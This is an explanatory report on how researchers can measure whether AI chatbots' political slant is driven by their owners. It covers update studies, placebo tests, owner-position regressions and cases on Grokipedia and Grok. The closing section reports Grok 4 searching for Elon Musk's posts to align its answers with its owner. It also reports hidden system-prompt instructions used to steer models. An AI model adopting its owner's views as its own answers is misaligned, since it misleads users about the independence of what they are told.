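| Sources considered, rejected and licensed, with political counts before and after each filter | Whether selection changed the balance of the text |
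| Small models trained with and without each filter | How much that selection changes slant |
| The base model and a copy from after each stage of post-training | The first two terms of the layer equation |
| Example answers, where they came from, and guidelines for raters | Whether slant came from staff or from another company's chatbot |
| Every system prompt, including hidden text in the developer interface, with dates | The effect of each change in instructions |
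| Search queries and ranked results for a fixed set of questions | Whether slant comes from the pages or from how the model uses them |

The paired small models matter most because they let researchers measure the effect of the owner's choices instead of arguing about it. They also cost little to train compared with a commercial model, though a filter may affect small and large models differently. A company that didn't want to publish its data could let an independent auditor run the comparison and release only the scores.

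The comparison still needs a neutral filter, and more than one could be reasonable. An auditor could train a small model with each of several filters that companies already use and treat the range of their scores as neutral. If the owner's version scores well outside that range, commercial reasons are an unlikely explanation.

That would establish owner-driven slant, which doesn't require a motive. To prove owner direction, an auditor would also need to know who asked for a filter, guideline or prompt, and what reason they gave. Software teams already log who changes their code, so recording these decisions too would take little extra work. Such a log would have shown who approved Grok's July instructions and whether anyone had approved the May instruction.

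## Measuring changes in slant when a model is updated

AI companies update their chatbots far more often than newspapers change hands. Researchers can study each update with difference-in-differences, the method behind the takeover studies. They compare the change in the updated chatbot's slant with the change in other companies' chatbots, just as the takeover studies compared a television station that changed owners with its local rivals. The owner usually stays the same, so the result is the effect of one update, not the owner's total influence. If an owner had moved a chatbot 20 points to the right before anyone started testing it, this method would not detect that shift.

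### What an update changes

A new model can differ from the old one in its pretraining text, post-training and general ability, and any of these could make its answers lean further right. A change to the system prompt gives better evidence about the owner, because researchers who have the old and new prompts can run both on the same model, as the *New York Times* did with Grok.

Unannounced changes are the hardest to study because the product name stays the same and researchers have to infer the date of the change from the chatbot's answers. If they search a month of data for the biggest jump in slant, they will find one even if nothing changed. A fair test compares that jump with the biggest jumps the same search finds in other chatbots' data.

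### Starting before the update

Researchers can't go back and ask a chatbot questions as it was last month. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, therefore recommends asking chatbots a wide range of questions every day or week, so that researchers already have earlier answers for comparison when a model is updated.

The questions should stay exactly the same. This makes the test much more precise, because differences between prompts cancel when the researcher subtracts the old score from the new one. With P prompts and R answers to each prompt before and after the update, the standard error of the change is

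√(σ_d² / P + 2σ_r² / (P × R)).

As before, σ_r is the standard deviation between repeated answers to the same prompt, and σ_d is the standard deviation of the update's effect across prompts. Suppose both are 10 points, and the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Asking the same 100 prompts once before and once after the update gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the estimated change in slant. Using 100 new prompts after the update would raise it to about 3.3 points.

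Some answers will change because the world has changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by using three types of question. "Endogenous" questions, such as one about the healthcare debate before 2024, should get the same answer whatever happens in the campaign. The answers to "exogenous" questions, such as which candidate voters trust on the economy, can change with events. "Baseline" questions came from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If an update changes the baseline answers as much as the political ones, it probably wasn't aimed at politics.

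The control group should include at least three or four other companies' chatbots. Some rivals will often get a new model in the same weeks, and the researcher should leave those out. Including an open model that runs on the researcher's own computer also helps. Nobody else can update that model, so if its scores move, something in the test has changed.

Eight weekly rounds of testing before the update would show whether the chatbot was already moving left or right. Daily rounds are better around the release. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times between July 6 and July 15, 2025, and a monthly test would have missed most of those changes.

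### A worked example with placebo updates

Fir is an invented chatbot whose owner has promised to make the next version less left-wing. A researcher puts the same prompts to Fir and four rivals for eight weeks before the release and eight weeks after. Fir's average score goes from −18 to −9, and the rivals' average goes from −22 to −20. Fir moved 9 points to the right and the rivals moved 2, so the estimated effect of the update is 7 points to the right.

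More answers from Fir would make the 7 points more precise, but they wouldn't show whether 7 points is unusual. New models often score differently for reasons that have nothing to do with the owner's politics. The researcher therefore needs placebo updates, which are releases by companies with no stated partisan aim, measured in the same way. The p-value is

(1 + number of placebo changes at least as large) / (1 + number of placebos).

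Suppose 15 of 19 placebo releases moved the score by less than 3 points, and the other four moved it by 4.8, 5.5, 6.1 and 8.2 points. Only one change is larger than Fir's 7 points, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. If the 8.2-point change was to the left, and the researcher had predicted in advance that Fir would move right, only rightward changes count and p = 1/20 = 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 placebos. Even 0.05 slightly overstates the evidence, since 19 releases from a few companies are not 19 independent cases.

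The researcher could also use placebo *dates*, when nobody released anything. If 99 such dates gave changes of no more than 1.5 points, then p = 0.01. So Fir's answers almost certainly changed, but there is much weaker evidence that they changed more than chatbots' answers usually do at a release, which is what matters for judging the owner.

A chatbot's political behavior can change a lot between ordinary releases. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored successive models on how consistently they treat paired prompts from opposite political sides. From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3, the scores were 54.4, 50.5, 67.5, 60.1 and 48.4 percent, an average change of 10 points per release. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 also changed by about 10 points per release, but the Claude models changed by only about 4. Although the score measures consistency, not left-right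 slant, a researcher who used only Claude releases as placebos could easily mistake a normal change in Grok for an exceptional one.

Grok's answers also vary more than other chatbots' to begin with. Across the 20 role-play scenarios that Khetan and Khetan used, its scores had a standard deviation of 30.8 points, compared with 13.0 for Claude and 15.8 for Gemini. One remedy is to divide each chatbot's change by its usual movement between rounds. If Fir normally moves by 2 points from week to week and the placebo chatbots by 1, Fir's change becomes 3.5 and four placebo chatbots have larger changes, so p rises to 5/20 = 0.25. This adjustment may be too strict, because much of the weekly noise averages out over eight weeks, so it is best to report p both with and without it.

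### The noise floor

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured how much chatbots' political judgments vary over a month. Twice a day for 30 days from September 13, 2026, Vasilyev asked Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, each in its consumer app, to rate 40 actions by the last four presidential administrations. Vasilyev tested Opus at two settings for how much effort it puts into an answer. The ratings ran from −5 to +5, according to each action's effect on the American population over 50 years.

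| Comparison | Average difference in the rating of one action |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Added after one day | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Added between day 1 and day 25, except Mistral | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Different chatbots, same day, except the two Opus settings | 0.67 to 0.88 |

The increase after one day probably comes from the order of the list, which Vasilyev shuffled daily but kept the same for both runs on a given day. A study of an update should therefore use the same set of orders before and after, or ask about each action in a separate conversation. Because these figures are for single actions and much of the noise cancels in an average over 40 actions, a panel can detect a smaller shift in the average than in a single action.

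Mistral drifted much further. Its ratings differed by 0.67 when taken a day apart and by about 1.0 when taken 25 days apart, mostly because of a single change to its system. On September 27, the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of the app, and the main visible sign was a renamed option. The average size of Mistral's ratings, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell by more than a point on a five-point scale.

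This extra caution could easily look like a move to the right in a slant score. Averaged across the chatbots, actions by the Obama administration scored +2.65 and those by the second Trump administration scored −2.95, a gap of 5.6 points. If every rating shrank toward zero by 22 percent, as Mistral's did on average, the gap would fall to 4.4 without any change in which side the chatbot favoured. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking the Trump actions that the chatbot rates positively, since caution would lower those ratings and a move to the right would raise them.

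Vasilyev found two other changes that the companies hadn't announced. On five days between September 15 and 21, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings to all four administrations. Its ratings returned to normal on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 didn't change during the study, and the cause is unknown. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and gave a different date for the end of its training data, but its ratings of presidents' actions hardly changed.

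Vasilyev tested these changes by shuffling the days at random. This treats each day as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are if a chatbot stays in the same state for several days. Mistral's change is still convincing, because on five of the eight measures, every daily value after the switch fell outside the range of values before it.

None of the three changes has a known political motive. They are a warning against treating every sudden shift as the owner's doing.

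### The 2024 election panel

The largest panel of this kind is older. From July 23 to November 12, 2024, Cen and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, some of which began with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat". When Joe Biden left the race, they added Kamala Harris but kept asking about Biden so that they could compare later answers with earlier ones. The study cost them about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. They used developer interfaces because the apps limited the number of questions and personalised their answers.

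The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far out of date, so their answers about Harris or Trump are no guide to current chatbots. The panel still shows what real and false updates look like. Cen and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the model's average answer to that question. GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly on October 2, when OpenAI switched it from its May version to its August version. No other company's model changed abruptly at the same time, as one would expect from a real update.

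On September 3, however, several Claude and GPT models jumped together, while Gemini did not. No known update explains this. Competitors rarely update their models on the same day, and the researchers had fixed the versions of at least two of the Claude models, so an unnoticed change in the researchers' own software seems at least as likely. The Perplexity model in the study also switched versions that day. Running an open model on their own computer could have helped the researchers tell whether the models or their software had changed.

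The September change was also trivial in at least some answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response changed from a statement that nobody could accurately predict the vote to an apology for being unable to predict it. The study's length limit may have caused another apparent jump, in a version of GPT-4o with web search, by cutting off more of the answers. Even with temperature set to zero and no web access, models' answers varied from day to day for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The data are public, so anyone with a new method for detecting updates can test whether it detects the GPT-4o switch without producing the same false alarms.

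### Detecting a change without defining left and right

People who disagree about what counts as left-wing can still agree that a chatbot's answers have changed. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that needs no political scale.

1. Ask a set of political questions several times each, before and after the possible change.
2. Turn every answer into an embedding and average the "before" and "after" sets separately.
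3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, mix its old and new answers and deal them at random into two new sets. Then measure the similarity of the new averages.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two averages are no more similar than the real ones.

Shuffling within each question means that a difference between questions can't pass for a change in the chatbot.

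They tried the test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by adding religious or political instructions to the system prompt. Some instructions told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention it, while the test questions were about politics in general. Across all the experiments, the test caught 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. It caught all 37 alterations to Grok 4, but these all used the same rewritten prompt, which gave Grok a conservative Christian outlook.

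The test's main weakness is that it also detects trivial changes. Kröger and Barkett cite earlier work in which even typing errors in a system prompt produced a positive result. They tried the test only on system prompts, not on retrained models. A new model will almost always write differently from the old one, so a positive result after a major release is very weak evidence of a change in political slant.

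Another problem is that repeated testing produces false alarms. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a daily test on one topic would raise about 18 a year even if the chatbot never changed. Retesting with fresh answers after each alarm would remove most of them. The method works best as a cheap way to decide when to run a full slant audit, especially for unannounced changes.

### Randomising the user

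An update can also change how a chatbot treats particular users while barely changing its average slant. Timoneda's experiment, which randomly assigned users' politics, was designed to detect differences in how chatbots treat users. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and open models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek in 7,500 conversations. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a low-stakes control, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda publicly preregistered the design.

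The scripted users revealed their views over several messages, asked their question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Each system had 50 conversations with each type of user on each topic, including users who revealed nothing. Two language models judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, which one. An answer that described both sides without endorsing any view counted as a refusal, so the refusal rates include answers that many other audits would count as balanced.

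On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Refused | Lowest and highest average position, by type of user | Users it refused more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Conservatives, slightly |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate | Everyone except strong conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | No clear difference |
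| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conservatives, slightly |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conservatives |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None | No difference |

GPT gave strong liberals clearly pro-choice answers and strong conservatives answers that averaged near the middle. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3 percent of those to everyone else. The averages for systems that usually refused are based on relatively few answers. When Timoneda assigned every refusal the extreme score that would most weaken the result, only GPT's tendency to follow the user on abortion remained.

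When DeepSeek refused the direct question, it had often already taken a side while the user was still describing their views. Its last reply before the question scored an average of 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals.

All six systems adapted their answers to the user's taste in pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain their restraint on abortion. All six condemned Nazism regardless of who asked. On climate change, where 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus, Grok averaged 9.64 with users who revealed nothing but 6.78 with strong sceptics. The other systems stayed close to 10 when they answered, although Gemma refused to take a position with sceptics about half the time. A system's behaviour on one contested topic was a poor guide to its behaviour on another. For example, DeepSeek refused most of the abortion questions but answered most of those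 on Catalan independence.

The users in the abortion conversations also asked about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned before. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion, leaning further towards gun rights when the user strongly opposed abortion. This result is less certain than the others because it was statistically significant with only one of the two judges.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

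Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, so its answers could be compared with those of Grok 4.3 in July. Each model gave 150 answers to each type of user, and GPT-5.5 judged them all.

| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
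| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 sided with both strong liberals and strong conservatives, although it answered only two questions from strong conservatives. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with strong liberals and answered conservatives much more often. If every refusal counts as 5, the overall average moves only from 5.10 to 4.72. An audit that reported only those two averages would show a small shift to the right and omit the change of nearly five points in the average answer to strong liberals.

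The change was not a uniform move towards conservatives. Grok 4.3's answers to moderate conservatives were less restrictive on average than Grok 3's, even though there were more of them. The average restrictiveness of answers to moderate liberals did not change.

The February data were not part of the preregistered study. Grok 3 is no longer available, so no one can repeat that half of the comparison with more conversations or other topics. The comparison also lacks a control group, such as another company's chatbot tested in both months. xAI released several other models between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, and any of them could have introduced the change. Timoneda notes that the shift fits Musk's public statements but that the data can't show whether xAI intended it.

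### When the comparison fails

New models are usually trained on newer text. If the text on the web has moved right since the last version, a neutral owner's chatbot might move right too, and that part of the change isn't owner-driven. Researchers can use other companies' chatbots to subtract that part only if those chatbots were retrained on similar text over the same period. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, compared 4,000 answers from different GPT versions and found that the newer ones appeared less left-leaning. New text could explain this, but so could deliberate post-training. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a set of about 500 prompts the company uses to find and fix political bias. Companies could help by saying which releases share a base model, since a change between those can't come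 from new pretraining text.

Retired versions are easier to plan for because companies often keep an old model available for a while after releasing its replacement. A researcher can then ask both models the same questions on the same day, so that news events can't explain differences in their answers. The researcher should compare refusals as well as positions. When Brookings tested Claude Sonnet 4 and its replacement, Sonnet 4.5, the older model regularly answered political quiz questions, while the newer one often refused even after several requests.

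Difference-in-differences also fails when a political shock affects every company at once. The Trump administration's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing may have been such a shock. If every company had responded by moving its chatbot five points to the right, the estimated effect for each would be zero.

Brookings avoided this problem by comparing chatbots with their own past results. It used the same wording as a 2024 study by the researcher David Rozado and found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots had moved meaningfully to the right, although Grok had moved right on one of the two quizzes. But Brookings ran the tests only a few months after the order, when some companies may not yet have released a new model in response. Gemini also refused to answer, so Brookings could not score it.

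In the more recent *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged. If the models started out left of centre, the extra hedging alone could have produced some of the drift, as extra caution would have done with Mistral's ratings of presidents. The timing doesn't show that the order caused the drift either.

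A better test of the order would compare companies and topics that it affected to different degrees. The order listed systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism" as examples of ideological bias, but a researcher could also ask chatbots about topics it didn't list, such as tax rates. Companies that sell to the American government had more reason to respond than DeepSeek did. Suppose the American chatbots moved 6 points to the right on the listed topics and 2 points on taxes, while DeepSeek moved 1 point on both. The estimated effect of the order would be (6 − 2) − (1 − 1) = 4 points. That shift might not be owner-driven, since the companies would be responding to a large customer.

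## Testing whether slant follows the owner's opinions and interests

If a chatbot's answers shift to the right after an update, the owner's influence may be the cause, but a large customer or newer training text could have the same effect. The owner is a more likely cause if the answers shift on the subjects the owner cares about, in the direction the owner prefers, and hardly change on other subjects.

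### Newspapers with money at stake

Political scientists have tested newspapers this way. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits on how many American television stations one company could own. *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) compared coverage of that change in newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from it with coverage in those whose parent companies didn't. According to Salt Lake Community College's *The Contemporary News Media Ecosystem*, 15 percent of the stories in papers whose owners stood to benefit mentioned any harm the change might do, compared with 58 percent in papers whose owners had no television business.

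The same law gave existing broadcasters free use of new airwaves, which the regulator valued at between $11 billion and $70 billion. *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* (Snider and Page, 1997) examined newspaper editorials from the first four months of 1996 about this gift. Every newspaper whose owner got a large share of its revenue from television supported the broadcasters, and every other newspaper that took a position opposed them.

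Most public interest groups on both the left and the right opposed the gift, so a newspaper's general politics can't easily explain which side it took, but its owner's finances can. Snider and Page acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that national papers such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* might have resisted pressure from their owners anyway. These papers were mostly in the group with little television revenue.

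### The owner-position test

The newspaper studies compared many owners on one issue. There are too few chatbot owners for that, so a researcher has to compare many issues for one owner.

1. Choose the issues, including some on which the owner disagrees with the party he usually supports.
2. Code the owner's public position on each issue before scoring any answers. For an owner on the right, +1 means he takes his party's side, −1 means he takes the other side, and 0 means he has no known position.
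3. Put the same questions to his chatbot and several rivals. On each issue, subtract the rivals' average slant score from his chatbot's score. The result is the chatbot's deviation, which is positive if it is to the right of its rivals.
4. Fit the regression

deviation = a + b × owner's position + error.

Here a is a general shift to the right unrelated to the owner's particular views, and b is the part that follows them. If the owner agreed with his party on everything, his position would always be +1 and nobody could separate a from b. The issues where he disagrees with his party are therefore the most informative.

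Hazel is an invented chatbot whose owner takes the conservative side on 15 issues and the liberal side on five. The table shows two patterns that an audit might find.

| | Average deviation on the 15 issues | Average deviation on the five issues | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel follows the party | +8 | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hazel follows its owner | +8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An audit of only the 15 issues would get the same result either way. In the second row, the deviation on the other five issues is zero rather than strongly negative, because the rivals lean left and already give the answer the owner prefers.

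To see whether chance could produce such a pattern, the researcher can shuffle the owner's positions among the issues and recalculate b many times. If the owner breaks with his party on only one issue out of 20, there are 20 possible arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05. With five such issues, there are 15,504 arrangements, so the p-value can be much lower.

The researcher should also compare Hazel's deviations with other people's positions. If the deviations match the positions of a dozen other well-known conservatives as well as they match the owner's, the test has found a type of conservatism rather than the owner's influence.

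Musk's record contains several possible departures. In December 2024 he defended visas for skilled foreign workers against other supporters of Donald Trump, and in June 2025 he attacked the Republicans' tax and spending bill for increasing the deficit. He has also supported a carbon tax. His views have changed over the years, so the coding should use his statements from a fixed period before the tested model's release.

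### Choosing a proxy before seeing the results

Nobody can observe what an owner privately wants from a chatbot, so the test needs a measurable proxy.

Political donations are public and easy to count, but they mostly show which party an owner prefers. Among newspapers, owners' donations had no statistically significant relationship with slant. Public statements cover individual issues, although an owner may exaggerate for an audience or say nothing about what matters most to him. Business interests are harder to fake because they appear in company accounts, and they often don't follow party lines, as with the airwaves. An owner's opinions can also conflict with his interests. Musk, for example, has called for an end to government subsidies for electric cars, which his company Tesla sells.

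With several proxies available, a researcher can keep trying them until one gives the expected result. Snider and Page openly describe a similar choice, which was what share of revenue from television to count as large. With a cutoff of 20 percent, the editorials divided perfectly, but the result for opinion articles was not statistically significant. With a cutoff of 10 percent, the result for opinion articles was significant, but the result for editorials weakened. They used 20 percent for both.

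If a chatbot's answers are unrelated to its owner's views, each proxy still has a 5 percent chance of passing the usual significance test. Trying five unrelated proxies raises the chance that at least one passes to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The problem is worse with an owner who posts as often as Musk, because anyone who starts with a strange answer from Grok and then searches his posts for something similar will probably find it.

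The researcher should publish the coding of the owner's statements before collecting any of the chatbot's answers. Two people who haven't seen the chatbot's scores should code the statements separately, using all the owner's posts from the chosen period or a random sample of them. The researcher should name one proxy as the main test and report the results for the others whatever they are.

### Grokipedia's biographies

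Musk calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and in October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia as a less biased alternative. Koch and Posztos asked whether Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians favour a party, exaggerate ideological differences or reflect Musk's politics.

They ran every sentence of each biography through a classifier, which estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's *lean* is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. The *lean shift* is the Grokipedia biography's lean minus the Wikipedia biography's, so a positive shift means the Grokipedia version reads further right.

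For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion in 2019. Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost exactly 1 for Grokipedia's sentence and almost exactly 0 for Wikipedia's.

In a February 2026 sample of 1,162 politicians, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies and 53 percent of Democrats' read further right on Grokipedia. The average shift was 0.126 for the 572 Republicans and 0.001 for the 590 Democrats. In November, Koch and Posztos collected the biographies again and added more politicians, mainly current officeholders and candidates, for a total of 1,614. The average shifts for the original politicians barely changed, although xAI had apparently rewritten part of Grokipedia in March.

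In Democrats' biographies, Grokipedia raised the probability that the author supports conservatives by 0.044 and the probability that the author supports liberals by 0.043. The text became more political in both directions, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. In Republicans' biographies, only the conservative probability rose noticeably.

For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos could compare lean with voting records, using a standard score that runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Lean rose by 0.437 per unit of this score on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia, about half as steeply. The shift between the two encyclopedias is approximately

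lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

A Republican with a score of 0.5 moves right by 0.18, and a Democrat with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos describe this as stretching the political spectrum. Their possible explanation, that the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, could apply to a model with any owner.

Stretching doesn't account for the rightward shift of 0.067 for a politician with a score of zero. But few members of Congress score close to zero, so the figure depends heavily on the straight line fitted through everyone else.

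The most direct test of Musk's influence used his political spending. His America PAC, a political spending committee, reported spending more than $270 million across the 2024 and 2026 campaigns. Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where it had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had spent nothing. Biographies moved right by 0.172 in the group with PAC spending and by 0.156 in the group without it. The difference of 0.016 (95 percent confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072) could easily be chance. Grokipedia also didn't edit articles in the group with PAC spending more often during the campaign.

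This rules out a large extra shift in favor of Republicans in the races Musk paid for. Any extra shift is probably no more than 0.072, half of what other Republicans get, but one of 0.05 would still fit the data.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether Musk influences Grokipedia in general. The test compares Republicans with other Republicans, so it would show no difference if he had ordered favourable treatment for the whole party. Campaign committees also tend to spend where money might win a seat, so their spending is a poor measure of whose views Musk shares. A better test would compare politicians he has praised with politicians he has attacked, matched by party and voting record. Musk has quarrelled with enough Republicans to make this comparison possible.

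Koch and Posztos also point out that their classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's position. Description alone may explain Wikipedia's slope of 0.210. Grokipedia's slope might be steeper partly because it describes positions in more detail, although the ratio between the two slopes was similar among the articles closest in length to Wikipedia's. Koch and Posztos also had no biographies from another company's model for comparison.

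### Which politicians Grokipedia favours

A left–right score can't show whether Grokipedia favours the particular kinds of conservative that Musk does. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) studied 1,394 current and former members of governments around the world. They gave each politician the scores experts had assigned to the politician's party on nine separate issues, such as economic policy, immigration and equality for gay and transgender people. Four language models, including Grok, then rated each biography from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

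Economic policy mattered most on Grokipedia. Ratings there were 0.22 points more favourable for politicians whose parties were one standard deviation further right on economics, and 0.10 points less favourable for those whose parties were one standard deviation more supportive of gay and transgender equality. On Wikipedia, the same difference in support for equality made ratings 0.08 points more favourable.

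Both results fit Musk's stated views, but the rest of the profile is less specific to him. Vlahos and colleagues don't list immigration among the significant influences on Grokipedia's ratings, although Musk often posts about it. Grokipedia was also more favourable to politicians whose parties were committed to free elections and democratic norms. Many economic conservatives with no connection to Musk would fit this profile equally well.

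Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia, as did the other three models. The result is therefore less likely to come only from using rival companies' models as judges, though nobody has checked the ratings against those of human readers. Vlahos and colleagues do not settle whether the pattern comes from Grok's training data or from the instructions xAI used to generate the articles. If it comes from the instructions, it is much better evidence that the owner directed the slant.

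### Grok and the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. It gave them writing tasks on 107 political propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", most of which came from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. It combined each proposition with 77 tasks, including essays, speeches and social media posts. The prompts asked the models to write about the proposition, to call it a good idea or to call it a bad idea. In total, there were 148,302 prompts, all in Swedish.

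Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each answer on a range from entirely for the proposition to entirely against it. Bruinsma and colleagues converted the labels to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged the scores for the neutral prompts, leaving out refusals. This gives each model's position on each issue, which the owner-position test requires.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar positions. ChatGPT's model differed mainly by writing more balanced text. Grok's pattern across the issues was the least like the others'. Its average correlation with the other five models was 0.63, while their averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

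| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five | Grok's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 | +1.25 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 | +1.13 |
| Allow deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 | +0.83 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 | +0.78 |
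| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 | −1.29 |

Grok was on the more conservative side every time. A tendency to support whatever proposition it gets could explain some of this. Grok wrote mostly one-sided supportive text on 50 of the 107 issues, more than any other model, and agreeing is the conservative answer to five of the six propositions in the table. But that tendency can't explain why Grok opposed a third legal gender. Its answers were also further from the Left Party's positions than any other model's and closer to those of the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

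Grok still didn't sound like the Sweden Democrats overall. It was about equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the main parties of the centre-left and centre-right. No model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, as saying that Musk wants Grok to reflect his views and that more of those values appear in its texts. The study itself doesn't code Musk's positions or mention him. Musk agrees with most of the nationalist right on migration, crime and gender, so the match between his views and Grok's texts is weak evidence for his personal influence. The results suggest that a in the regression is above zero on these subjects, but they don't provide an estimate of b.

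The data could help to test whether Grok's slant follows Musk's opinions and interests. The 107 propositions include a bonus for people who buy electric cars, an age limit for social media and an increase in labour immigration. Musk owns a car company and a social network, and he has argued with his own side about skilled migrants. Researchers could code his opinions and business interests on all 107 propositions and test both against Grok's deviations. The coders shouldn't have read the table above.

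Human coders also need to finish checking the labels on the 540 answers that Bruinsma and colleagues set aside for this.

### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok wrote in its visible reasoning that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then searched X for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

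Others found the same behaviour. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the same conflict and got an answer in which 54 of the 64 citations were about Musk's views. The Decoder reports that Grok also looked for Musk's opinions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes Grok's reasoning in one case, which included the phrase "alignment with Elon Musk's view".

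A search for posts from Musk's account is unusually direct evidence because it is an action the product took, whereas a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its answer. A general conservative slant would not cause the product to search for Musk's posts in particular.

The behaviour wasn't consistent. Willison cites another user who asked the same question and saw Grok search for its own past statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

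Willison doubts that xAI instructed Grok to look for Musk's views, although that would be the simplest explanation. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt included an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy and a statement that xAI had built Grok. Willison's best guess was that Grok identified Musk as xAI's owner and looked for his opinion when someone asked for its own.

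Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said Grok had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, and so had searched for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

xAI had an obvious reason to call the behaviour a mistake, but Willison had reached that view before the company commented, and the effect of the word "you" is consistent with it. The prompt can't rule out a cause in post-training. If raters had rewarded agreement with Musk, or example answers had shown it, Grok might have learned to look for his views without any written instruction. Someone with access to the model could test this by telling Grok that another company had built it. If the searches for Musk's views stopped,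 they probably came from Grok's reasoning about its identity. If they continued, training would be a more likely cause.

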